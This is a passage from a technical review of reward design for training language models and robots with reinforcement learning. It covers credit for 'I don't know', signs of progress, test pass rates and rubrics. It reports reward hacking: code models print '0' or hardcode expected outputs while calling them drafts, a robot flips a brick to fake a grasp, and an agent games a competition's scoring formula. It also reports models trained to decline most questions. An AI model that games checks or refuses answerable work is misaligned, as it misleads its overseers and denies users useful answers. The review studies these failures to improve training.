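Below the threshold, the rule was less reliable, because p can rise during training. In one logic variant where p started at 95% of c, all four runs first drifted towards the safe answer, then came back and ended up giving the true answer on 68–85% of the relevant items. Four comparison runs rewarded the risky answer at random, at the model's initial success rate, so getting better at the task brought no extra reward. All four collapsed. Comparing c with the starting p can therefore be too pessimistic for a model that makes enough attempts to keep improving.

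This suggests starting with a low safe credit and raising it once the model succeeds more often. In a harder logic variant, when the model trained with p at 92% of c from the start for 160 steps, it gave the true answer on at most 47% of the relevant items. When it first trained with a lower safe credit, it stayed at or above 67% in all three runs.

Making the safe credit very small caused the opposite mistake. When p was three times c, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct and reported bugs in most of the rest. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's usual division by the spread of rewards, and they note that this division moves the threshold.

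### Credit for "I don't know"

Saying "I don't know" is the safe option for a language model answering factual questions. A binary reward gives it 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading helps explain why models state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

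They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and scoring it accordingly. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

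This is the c-against-p rule in different units. If we shift and rescale the scores so that a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, "I don't know" earns t. Penalising errors therefore creates the same incentive as giving partial credit for abstaining, and a perfect optimiser abstains when its confidence is below t.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, this sets the threshold at 0.5. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the question-answering benchmark CRAG, where the model could consult retrieved documents. The second column converts each reward to the 0-to-1 scale.

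| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent credit c | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary reward) | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

With no credit for abstaining, the model guesses almost every time and gets nearly 40% of the questions wrong. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 halves the errors and lowers accuracy by only 3.7 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 makes the model abstain on another 9.7% of questions, but correct answers fall by 6.1 points and wrong ones by only 3.6, so most of the extra abstentions replace correct answers. This is expected under the rule, since the extra abstentions should fall on questions where the model has between a 50% and a 75% chance of being right.

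### Models that decline too much

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found the same +1/0/−1 reward far more restrictive when they used it to train two models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined 53.6% of the questions and answered 34.9% correctly, compared with 56.3% correct under a binary reward. Qwen2.5 7B declined 83.0% and answered 11.9% correctly, down from 23.0% before training.

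They trace this to groups of attempts that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training. In a group of seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, it would assign the same advantages if abstaining earned −0.9 instead of 0. In these groups, a tiny credit for abstaining therefore encourages it as strongly as a large one. With the smallest batch size Gao and colleagues tried, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning.

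*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and argues that abstaining can also disable the term that keeps the model close to its reference copy. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions a TruthRL model answers barely changed when they retrained it with different abstention rewards. In the table above, however, the share changed steadily, and it is not clear which result is more typical.

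*KARL* sets the credit for abstaining separately for each question. If at least one attempt in the group is correct, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1. Half of the training data in a first stage uses a plain binary reward, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to decline. The resulting Llama model answered 42.7% of the Natural Questions correctly, got 16.7% wrong and declined the rest.

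We can score these models on the +1/0/−1 scale by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. The *KARL* models beat the models trained directly on that scale in seven of eight comparisons, such as 26.0 to 23.4 for Llama on Natural Questions. Direct training therefore often failed to find the policy that scores highest on its own reward, which suggests an inversion in training. However, six of the eight comparisons use questions unlike those in the training data.

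*TIAR* and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, also lower the credit for abstaining as the model's success rate on a question rises. In both, the basic rewards for answering and abstaining are still equal at a success rate of 0.5. The adjustment strengthens the incentive to abstain below that threshold and to answer above it, without moving the threshold.

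*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also suggests that very generous partial credit can do less harm than the reward values alone would lead one to expect. Abstaining earned 1, the same as a correct answer, so a perfect optimiser would decline every question it was not certain about. The trained model, Qwen3 8B, declined 55.2% of the questions on one benchmark and 27.5% on another, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper attributes this to the model making the smallest change in behaviour that earns a high reward, which is to keep giving correct answers when confident and decline otherwise. An abstention also never scores higher than a correct answer in the same group, so the model has no incentive to give up answers that it reliably gets right.

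### When playing safe is what the designer wants

Whether a safe choice is an inversion depends on v, the value of the safe result to the designer on a scale where failure is 0 and full success is 1. If c is higher than v, the reward favours the safe result when p is between v and c, although the designer would prefer the attempt. If c is lower than v, the reward favours the attempt when p is between c and v, although the designer would prefer the safe result. If c equals v, the objective has no inversion, even if the agent plays safe nearly every time.

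For the trivial program that prints a zero, v is close to 0, so almost any safe credit for it is too high. "I don't know" is different because a wrong answer can do damage. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets the penalty for errors by field of use, and suggests 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. Those penalties correspond to credits of 0.99 and 0.5, so a model with a 95% chance of being right should decline the medical question and answer the homework one. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the credit as the value of what happens after the model stops. If a person takes over the question, c should reflect how well that usually turns out.

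The value an evaluation gives to abstaining also determines which model scores best. Zhang and colleagues note that any single score has to place an abstention somewhere between a right and a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues conclude that an abstention reward of 0 works best, but their main score also counts an abstention as 0. If we count it as +0.5, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. Similarly, the Qwen model that declined 83% of the Natural Questions scores far below the *KARL* version on the reliability score in *KARL* (26.0 to 51.3), but above it on the +1/0/−1 scale (6.8 to 2.1).

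The same test applies to time. If a one-step delay really reduces the result's value to the designer by 5%, submitting the six-test program early is the right decision. But designers often choose gamma to keep training stable, and in that case it doesn't measure how much value they lose by waiting.

Different users of one model may also put different values on "I don't know", so no fixed credit for it suits them all. Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for evaluations, would let each user choose their own. But when *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model this way, with a random threshold for each example, the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports much finer control with a different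 training method.

Zhang and colleagues instead remove abstention from the reward. They train the model only to answer correctly, and a separate estimator withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. When both methods answered the same share of questions, their method's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. A user who values abstentions differently can move the threshold without retraining the model.

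## Credit for signs of progress that can be produced without progress

Progress is often hard to measure, so designers reward a sign that usually accompanies it. A program that runs without crashing is more likely to be correct than one that crashes, and a robot that has lifted an object is closer to putting it somewhere. But training reinforces any behavior that produces the sign, and the easiest way to produce it may do nothing for the task.

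Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions to convert dates, of which 400 run without crashing and 20 are correct. Programs that run are correct 5% of the time, compared with 2% overall, so running looks like a useful sign of progress. If the designer rewards it, training favours the programs that run most reliably. A program that prints a fixed date and stops will never crash, but it will never be correct. Once the model writes mostly such programs, nearly all of them run and almost none convert dates. The 5% figure came from programs the model wrote before it was rewarded for running code, so it is a poor guide to the programs it writes afterwards.

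### The brick that the robot flipped over

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. With a binary reward for stacking, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. The researchers therefore added partial credit of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it.

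While Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards, the agent learned to earn the grasping credit by flipping the brick over instead of grasping it. They explain that the reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. DeepMind (2020) identifies this point as the bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down.

DeepMind says the reward depended on the height of that face. According to a comment under *Specification gaming*, the LessWrong copy of the same post, the agent instead received a fixed reward once the face was more than 3 cm up. A flipped brick therefore brought the same reward as a properly held one, and lifting it further added nothing. According to the same comment, flipping the brick also made it harder to stack, which was the real task.

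Stacking still earned more total reward than flipping. The arm collected its reward at every step of a 150-step episode, so flipping the brick at step 20 would earn about 130 × 0.25, or 32.5, while stacking it by step 50 would earn about 100, ignoring discounting. A perfect optimiser would have stacked the bricks, which makes this an inversion in training.

Popov and colleagues report two other failures from the same design work. In one, the agent gripped the brick in a way that didn't suit stacking. In the other, it kept hold of the brick, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

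The most detailed reward also gave between 0.25 and 0.5 for moving the held brick closer to its place on the other one. When both bricks started on the table, only this version led the agent to solve the whole task. With credit for reaching and grasping alone, the agent quickly learned to grasp but got no further.

They also trained the agent without partial credit by starting episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack the bricks, so the agent often began close to success. With these starting points, the binary reward was enough, and every run learned the task within a million steps. This method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task.

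### Credit for code that runs

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write programs in less common languages such as Lua, Fortran and OCaml. Each program reads an input and prints an answer, which the training software compares with the expected one. For their main models, they used GRPO with a binary reward for passing every test.

They also tried partial credit when training Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems in Lua. A program that finished without an error but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2, while one that passed every test still earned 1.

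The models trained this way scored lower than the one trained on the binary reward, both on a Lua version of the LiveCodeBench benchmark and on held-out problems from Codeforces, the source of the training problems. These scores count only fully correct programs. On LiveCodeBench, the binary-reward model solved 23% of problems, up from 11% before training. The gap was particularly large on Codeforces, which Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues take as clear evidence that the other models had learned to abuse the credit.

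The LiveCodeBench gap is weaker evidence because other binary runs with the same settings scored low enough to overlap with the partial-credit runs, although those runs used an earlier version of the training data. The discussion of the results also gives the wrong comparison model. It refers to the model trained on Fortran, while the table of scores lists the one trained on Lua. The Lua model is the sensible comparison, since a model trained on Fortran would differ in more than its reward.

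The programs are better evidence than the scores. During training, average partial credit rose faster than average full credit. That could be harmless, since a model might learn to write valid Lua before it learns to solve problems in it. But when the researchers read the outputs, they often found the model announcing a "draft" answer and then writing a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0".

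Such a program pays for the same reason as the trivial program under Sijwali and Saha's staged credit: it earns its 0.2 every time, while an honest attempt may earn nothing. Here the attempt has the higher expected reward only if its chance of success is more than a quarter of its chance of earning nothing. A model that solves 5% of problems and crashes on 40% averages 0.16, so it does better by printing "0". If it crashed on only 10%, it would average 0.22 and the honest attempt would win. The credit is therefore most dangerous when the model barely knows the language, which is also when a designer is most tempted to offer it. (GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which magnifies small credits, can make matters worse.)

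Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests, which are examples included with some problems. These tests at least compare the program's output with the right answer, but the model learned to write the expected outputs into the program, again calling the result a draft.

In the end the researchers kept the binary reward, and it worked even though the untrained model solved the Fortran training problems on only 0.09% of attempts. Each problem got a group of 32 attempts, so at most about 3% of groups would have contained a success at the start. After training, the model solved 15% of the Fortran version of LiveCodeBench, up from roughly 0%. During training, the researchers also added advice on common Fortran mistakes to the prompt, which helped.

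Programs also became more likely to run without errors, even though the reward gave no separate credit for this. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors, as classified by another language model, fell from 55% to 35% after training on the binary reward. A correct program has to run, so rewarding correctness already favours code that runs.

Two smaller models trained with the binary reward, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve on the Codeforces problems, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

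### Print statements from a second copy of the model

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) used another kind of sign with more success. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 12 data-science competitions from Kaggle. For each competition, the agent writes a program that loads data, trains a predictive model and saves predictions for a test set. A small mistake anywhere in the program can leave the agent with no valid submission. On image tasks, even loading the data was hard for a model this small.

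To see how far a program gets, Yang and colleagues had a second copy of the language model, which training never changed, insert print statements into the program. Its instructions listed seven lines to print, such as "loaded data" and "trained model", each after the step it describes. The training software then ran the program and searched its output for those lines.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
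| Program fails completely, for example when importing packages | −10 |
| Program fails later | −10, plus 0.1 for each line found |
| Program produces a valid submission | The competition score, usually between −1 and 1 |

A program that prints all seven lines once and then fails gets −9.3. Almost any valid submission earns at least 8 points more, so there is little reason to print the lines instead of finishing. On a scale where complete failure is 0 and a valid submission with a score of 0.6 is 1, all seven lines together are worth less than 0.07, while the credit for running Lua code was worth 0.2.

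When lower competition scores are better, the scale can rank a working program below one that crashes immediately, because Yang and colleagues flip the sign of those scores. On a task about predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the untrained model, prompted within a search program, had an error of 11.48. Its reward would be −11.48, which is less than a program gets for crashing immediately. The trained model reached an error of about 1.08, so this flaw evidently didn't stop it from learning.

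Yang and colleagues use a frozen copy to insert the print statements because an agent that inserted its own would have an incentive to print "loaded data" without loading anything. The frozen copy isn't rewarded for its output, so training can't push it towards false reports.

This protection looks incomplete, though. The search covers the program's terminal output, and the described method doesn't remove lines that the agent wrote in its original program, so an agent that printed "loaded data" on its own would presumably get the credit too. It is also unclear whether repeated lines count again. If they do, a training loop that prints its loss 120 times could add 12 points, and a program that then failed would score higher than most valid submissions. Yang and colleagues don't report either problem.

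The researchers tested the partial credit on three tasks. Average scores rose and levelled off sooner with it. Without it, one run on a plant-disease task never produced a valid submission, and the researchers saw such failures more often when they left out the print statements.

These averages exclude the partial credit, so the agent couldn't raise them just by collecting lines. But they count every invalid submission as −10, so they mostly measure how often the agent produces a valid one. If valid submissions score 0.6, raising their share from 50% to 90% lifts the average by more than 4 points, while raising their score to 0.7 lifts it by at most 0.1. The test therefore supports the claim that partial credit helped the agent reach valid submissions sooner, but gives little evidence about whether those submissions were better.

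The trained model also beat the prompted large models it was compared with on 8 of the 12 tasks. We can't attribute that result to the print statements alone, because the method also gave more weight to slow programs and asked the agent to improve earlier solutions.

When only the final score was rewarded, the agent skipped training a model on a task about finding the phrase in a tweet that expresses its sentiment. Instead, it wrote code that computed the competition's scoring formula and searched the test input for the best-scoring phrase. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of intermediate feedback, since an agent that struggles to load the training data can learn not to use it.

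### Why DeepCoder's authors refused partial credit

Luo, Tan and colleagues, by contrast, gave no partial credit when they trained DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a 14-billion-parameter code model, on 24,000 programming problems in 2025. The model earned a reward only when its program passed every test sampled for a problem. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, they chose this binary reward because partial rewards could lead to reward hacking.

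A strict reward also depends on good tests, since a program that passes weak tests may still be wrong. According to The Decoder's *Deepcoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, every problem had at least five tests, and the reward used the 15 hardest when there were many. The researchers also removed problems whose official solutions failed the tests.

The model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6%. This shows that a binary reward was enough, but not that partial credit would have done worse. The starting model could already solve about half of the benchmark, so it needed much less help than a 3-billion-parameter model that struggles to load images. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a later model that also learned from an outcome reward, on 24,000 problems from similar sources.

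### When a sign is safe to pay for

The signs in these experiments differ in how easily an agent can produce them without making progress.

| Sign | Who produces it | What the check establishes | Way to earn it without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick is 3 cm up | The agent | The height of one point on the brick | Flip the brick |
| Program runs | The agent | It finished without an error | Print "0" |
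| Program passes public tests | The agent | It gives the known answers | Copy the answers into the program |
| "Loaded data" appears | A frozen copy of the model | The line appeared in the output | Print the line directly |

Having someone other than the agent produce the sign helps only if the agent can't produce it too. A designer could have the frozen copy print a random code that changes on every run. The agent couldn't guess the code, so lines it printed itself would earn nothing. But the frozen copy's lines would still show only that the program reached a certain point. A program that loads the data, trains a useless model on ten rows and then crashes would earn most of the credit without faking any lines.

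Checking a sign of progress helps to the extent that the check measures the progress itself. A second measurement in the robot's reward, such as whether the fingers were touching the brick on both sides, would have distinguished a lifted brick from a flipped one. For code, the check has to use inputs whose answers the agent doesn't know. The public tests compared real outputs with correct answers, but the agent knew those answers.

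The effect of the credit also depends on whether success requires the sign. If it does, every complete solution receives the credit too, so the credit can't make a complete solution score lower than an imitation. If it doesn't, a good solution may receive less reward than a worse one that shows the sign. Some valid data-science programs never compute a training or test loss, so they print only five of the seven lines. Suppose the reward had added 0.1 per line to the competition score. A program with a score of 0.66 and five lines would receive 1.16, while one with a score of 0.55 and all seven lines would receive 1.25. Yang and colleagues avoid this by replacing the credit with the competition score as soon as a submission is valid.

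A sign of progress can be necessary for success and still be unsafe to reward. A correct program must run, yet the model learned to print "0". Because every complete solution shows the sign, an imitation can't outscore one. But an agent that rarely succeeds is mostly choosing between an imitation and an honest attempt that will probably fail, so the honest attempt needs to earn the credit as reliably as the imitation does. If the designer gives credit only for running without errors, a date function that crashes on one unusual format earns nothing, while a program that prints the same date every time earns full credit.

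## Pass rates and rubrics that rank failures wrongly

Passing a unit test is better evidence of progress than running without an error. But the pass rate counts every test equally, so a program that passes many tests without doing much of the task can score higher than one that is a single fix away from working. The same problem occurs when a judge scores a written answer against a list of criteria.

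### A shortcut that passes eight of ten tests

Suppose the date function must return every date in the form 2026-03-07. Eight of the ten tests supply a date already in that form, and the other two supply dates such as "7 March 2026". A program that returns its input unchanged passes eight tests, even though it converts nothing and no small fix would make it work.

Another program recognises every format but leaves out leading zeros, so it returns 2026-3-7. It passes only the three tests where the month and day both have two digits. Two of those are among the eight easy tests and one is a conversion test. Correcting one formatting instruction would make it pass all ten.

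If two other attempts in the group pass four and five tests, the rewards are 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. GRPO then gives the shortcut an advantage of +1.60 and the nearly correct program −1.07, so training makes the shortcut more likely and the nearly correct program less likely. Squaring the pass rate would change these numbers but not the ranking of the four attempts.

Neither program is useful as it stands, and a complete program still earns the highest reward, so the objective is not inverted. But a model that often writes the nearly correct program will probably soon write the complete one. By discouraging the nearly correct program, the pass rate can lead training away from the complete one. A binary reward gives both programs 0 and does not push the model toward either.

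Giving the conversion tests more weight helps only if the weight is large enough to offset their small number. If each easy test has weight 1 and each conversion test has weight w, the shortcut scores 8 and the nearly correct program scores 2 + w, so w must exceed 6 for the nearly correct program to rank higher. If there were 80 easy tests and each program passed the same share of them, w would have to exceed 60.

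### Pass rates against binary rewards

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards while keeping everything else the same. They trained three models on 3,521 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset and tested them on 403 others. Each run had 768 updates, each using 64 problems with 16 attempts per problem.

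They used GRPO for all three models. For one model they also used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward and doesn't divide by the spread. Both methods are critic-free, meaning they don't train a second model to predict rewards.

In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts does. All figures are percentages.

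| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Pass@1 is nearly the same under both rewards, except for Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward leads by 2.2 points. The binary reward leads on pass@16 every time, by about 2 points. In the first GRPO run, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but its lead disappeared later.

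This is good evidence that the pass rate didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm. In the first GRPO run, the two trained models disagreed on only 23 of the 403 test problems. The model trained with the binary reward solved 15 of them, and the model trained with the pass rate solved the other 8. If each disagreement were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. All four comparisons went in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they all used the same test problems.

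Li and colleagues also tried two variants on the same model with GRPO.

- **Weighted tests.** They sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard, according to how often three models passed them, one of which was the starting model itself, and gave harder tests more weight. The result was 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16.
- **Two stages.** They used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. The result was 40.6% and 57.8%, almost identical to using the binary reward throughout.

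Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, so a shortage of intermediate scores doesn't explain these results. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction in which the pass-rate feedback was pushing the model.

### Whether the updates lead towards a correct program

They took a model from early in a pass-rate run and chose 392 problems on which all sixteen attempts had failed. For each problem they obtained a correct program from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They then made one small GRPO update using only the failed attempts and measured

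change = log(probability of the correct program after the update) − log(probability before it).

A positive change means the update made the correct program more likely. Under the pass rate, the changes clustered near zero. A binary reward would have produced exactly zero change, because every attempt had failed. When the researchers added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group and gave it a reward of 1, the changes were noticeably more positive under both rewards.

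That last comparison is generous, since the added program was closely related to the one they were measuring. The probe also tracks only one correct program per problem, so it would miss progress towards a different solution. But the probe suggests that the denser reward added little useful direction in the cases where designers most want it to help.

Li and colleagues then repeated the update on 20 randomly chosen problems, using one attempt at a time. In many groups, updating on some attempts made the correct program more likely and updating on others made it less likely, so the effects partly cancelled out.

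To find out why, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a failure as helpful if it was close to the correct program and needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on guesswork that happened to fit the tests, or was too slow.

Of the 392 problems, 318 had both harmful and helpful failures. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In the rest, the pass rate ranked the two correctly or tied them. That is better than chance, but many updates would still push the model in the wrong direction.

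In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program got a positive advantage while at least one helpful program got a negative one. A problem needed only one program of each kind among its sixteen to count.

One of their examples is a problem that gives the program a grid of whole numbers. For each position, the program must return the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345 (the remainder after dividing by 12,345). An obvious shortcut is to multiply all the numbers together once and divide by each in turn. The division must use the full product, because taking the remainder first can give the wrong answer. With the numbers 5, 2,469 and 2, the full product is 24,690, which leaves a remainder of 0. Dividing 0 by 5 gives 0, but the right answer for that position is 4,938.

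On a large grid, the full product becomes so large that the shortcut runs out of time. The usual solution avoids division by multiplying the product of the numbers before each position by the product of those after it, taking remainders along the way. The shortcut still passed 84% of the tests. Another attempt, which Li and colleagues considered more helpful, contained a logical error and passed fewer. The update made the shortcut more likely and the other attempt less likely.

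These labels depend on a language model's judgement of which failures were close to success. Li and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis with GPT-5.4 as a second judge and with three other prompts, one of which hid the pass rates. The share of reversals stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share of problems with conflicting advantages was 57.4% in the original analysis but between 21.5% and 42% with every other combination of judge and prompt, so the reversals are the more dependable finding.

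The experiments also leave out methods that do use a critic, such as PPO, and they cover only competition-style problems in Python.

### Weighting tests by how many attempts pass them

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that partial credit for passing tests can work if the weights correct for the number of easy tests. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of their model's attempts passed it before training. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy.

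If a share ρⱼ of attempts passes test j, and that test has weight wⱼ, the group's mean reward is the sum of wⱼρⱼ over all tests. When most tests are easy, the easy tests make up most of this mean. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias and argue that it makes training favour passing a few more easy tests over progress on hard ones.

The mean is the same for every attempt in a group, though, so it can't change which attempt ranks higher. The ranking of two programs depends on the tests where their results differ. In the date example, the shortcut passes six more easy tests than the nearly correct program and one fewer conversion test, which is why w had to exceed 6. The mean does affect whether training encourages an attempt. In an example from Wang and colleagues with 100 easy tests and one hard test, a program that passes the hard test still gets a negative advantage because it passes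 only 90 easy tests, while the average attempt passes 95.

Their method, VeRPO, recalculates the weights for each group:

wⱼ = exp(−2ρⱼ) ÷ (number of tests with a similar ρ + a tiny constant)

The numerator gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass. The denominator makes tests of similar difficulty share their weight, so 100 easy tests together count about as much as one would. (The method counts similar tests smoothly, so that nearby values of ρ contribute more than distant ones.)

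Suppose that in the date example, 90% of attempts pass each easy test and 10% pass each conversion test. The table shows how three sets of weights score the two programs.

| Weights | Shortcut | Nearly correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (pass rate) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Difficulty only, exp(−2ρ) | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| Difficulty, divided by the number of similar tests | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Weighting by difficulty makes a conversion test count about five times as much as an easy test, which isn't quite enough to reverse the ranking. The division reverses it by raising the ratio to about twenty.

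VeRPO also adds a binary reward for passing every test. With one try per problem, Qwen3-8B's average pass@1 was 1.26 points higher when trained with VeRPO than with GRPO using a binary reward. When the model could see test results and try up to four times, the gain was 3.12 points on average and 8.83 points on Codeforces problems.

Not all of that gain comes from partial credit, because VeRPO also gives less reward to solutions that take more tries and doesn't divide advantages by the spread of rewards. The table below separates these effects for the version that allows up to four tries. The last column is the mean over five benchmarks, including Codeforces.

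| Reward | Codeforces (%) | Mean of five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.6 | 51.5 |
| Binary, VeRPO's other changes | 34.7 | 52.5 |
| Pass rate alone | 29.4 | 50.7 |
| Difficulty weights alone | 35.2 | 51.7 |
| VeRPO weights alone | 37.6 | 53.7 |
| Pass rate plus binary | 35.8 | 53.1 |
| Difficulty weights plus binary | 35.1 | 52.0 |
| VeRPO weights plus binary | 40.4 | 55.0 |

About 3 of the 8.83 points remain when VeRPO gives no partial credit, so partial credit accounts for the other 5.8. Difficulty weights on their own did little to improve the mean, and they did slightly worse than the plain pass rate when combined with the binary reward. The correction for the number of similar tests appears to be the part that matters.

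### Do the two studies conflict?

They agree on the plain pass rate. Wang and colleagues also found that, used alone, it did worse on average than a binary reward.

The papers differ on whether better weights can help. Li and colleagues gave hard tests more weight, saw no improvement, and concluded that performance is limited by something more fundamental than weighting. But their weights stayed fixed during training, while VeRPO's change with the model's current success rates. They also didn't use the binary reward alongside the weighted one. Their experiment therefore doesn't rule out VeRPO's approach, though its result is consistent with the weak results for difficulty weights in the table above.

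The settings differ too. Li and colleagues gave the model one try per problem, where VeRPO gained only 1.26 points. Their clearest difference was on pass@16, which Wang and colleagues don't report. Neither paper reports repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two could be partly noise.

The two explanations are also compatible. One reason a useless shortcut can have a high pass rate is that many of the tests are easy, and VeRPO's weights address that. The weights can't raise the score of a nearly correct program that passes no tests. If the date function handled every format but added a stray character to each output, it would score 0 under any set of weights. Applying VeRPO's weights to the 392 groups that Li and colleagues studied would show how many of the reversals come from easy tests.

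### Adding up criteria instead of tests

Many tasks, such as answering a medical question, have no unit tests. Developers often write a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of criteria with weights. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it "compensation" when an answer misses a critical criterion but wins back the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack. Telling the user to call an ambulance has a weight of 5, and nine lesser criteria, such as listing risk factors and using clear headings, have a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets all nine but never mentions an ambulance earns 9/14, or 0.64, while a single sentence telling the user to call one earns 5/14, or 0.36.

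Criteria with equal weights may still not count equally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge that gives graded scores may separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.9 on one criterion adds four times as much to the reward as raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 on another.

Misranking is more serious with rubrics than with code. A program can pass all its tests, but few answers meet every criterion in a rubric, and some criteria conflict. For example, an answer that covers every relevant fact is unlikely to be short. When no answer can earn full credit, the weights determine which criteria the model gives up, and badly chosen weights can make the objective itself score a worse answer above a better one.

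Economists have studied a similar problem in how firms pay employees. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employee divides effort between several tasks, paying more for results on the easily measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. In some cases, a fixed wage works better.

### Scores that rose while answers got worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong language model as judge, and checked the results with three frontier models.

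With the weak judge, many of the gains were false. By the end of training on medical questions, all three frontier models rejected 65% of the criteria the judge had newly credited, up from 39% at the start. Often the answer met only part of a criterion, or the judge credited something the answer had merely implied. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

But a better judge didn't make the rubric a good measure of quality. The three frontier models compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

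| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

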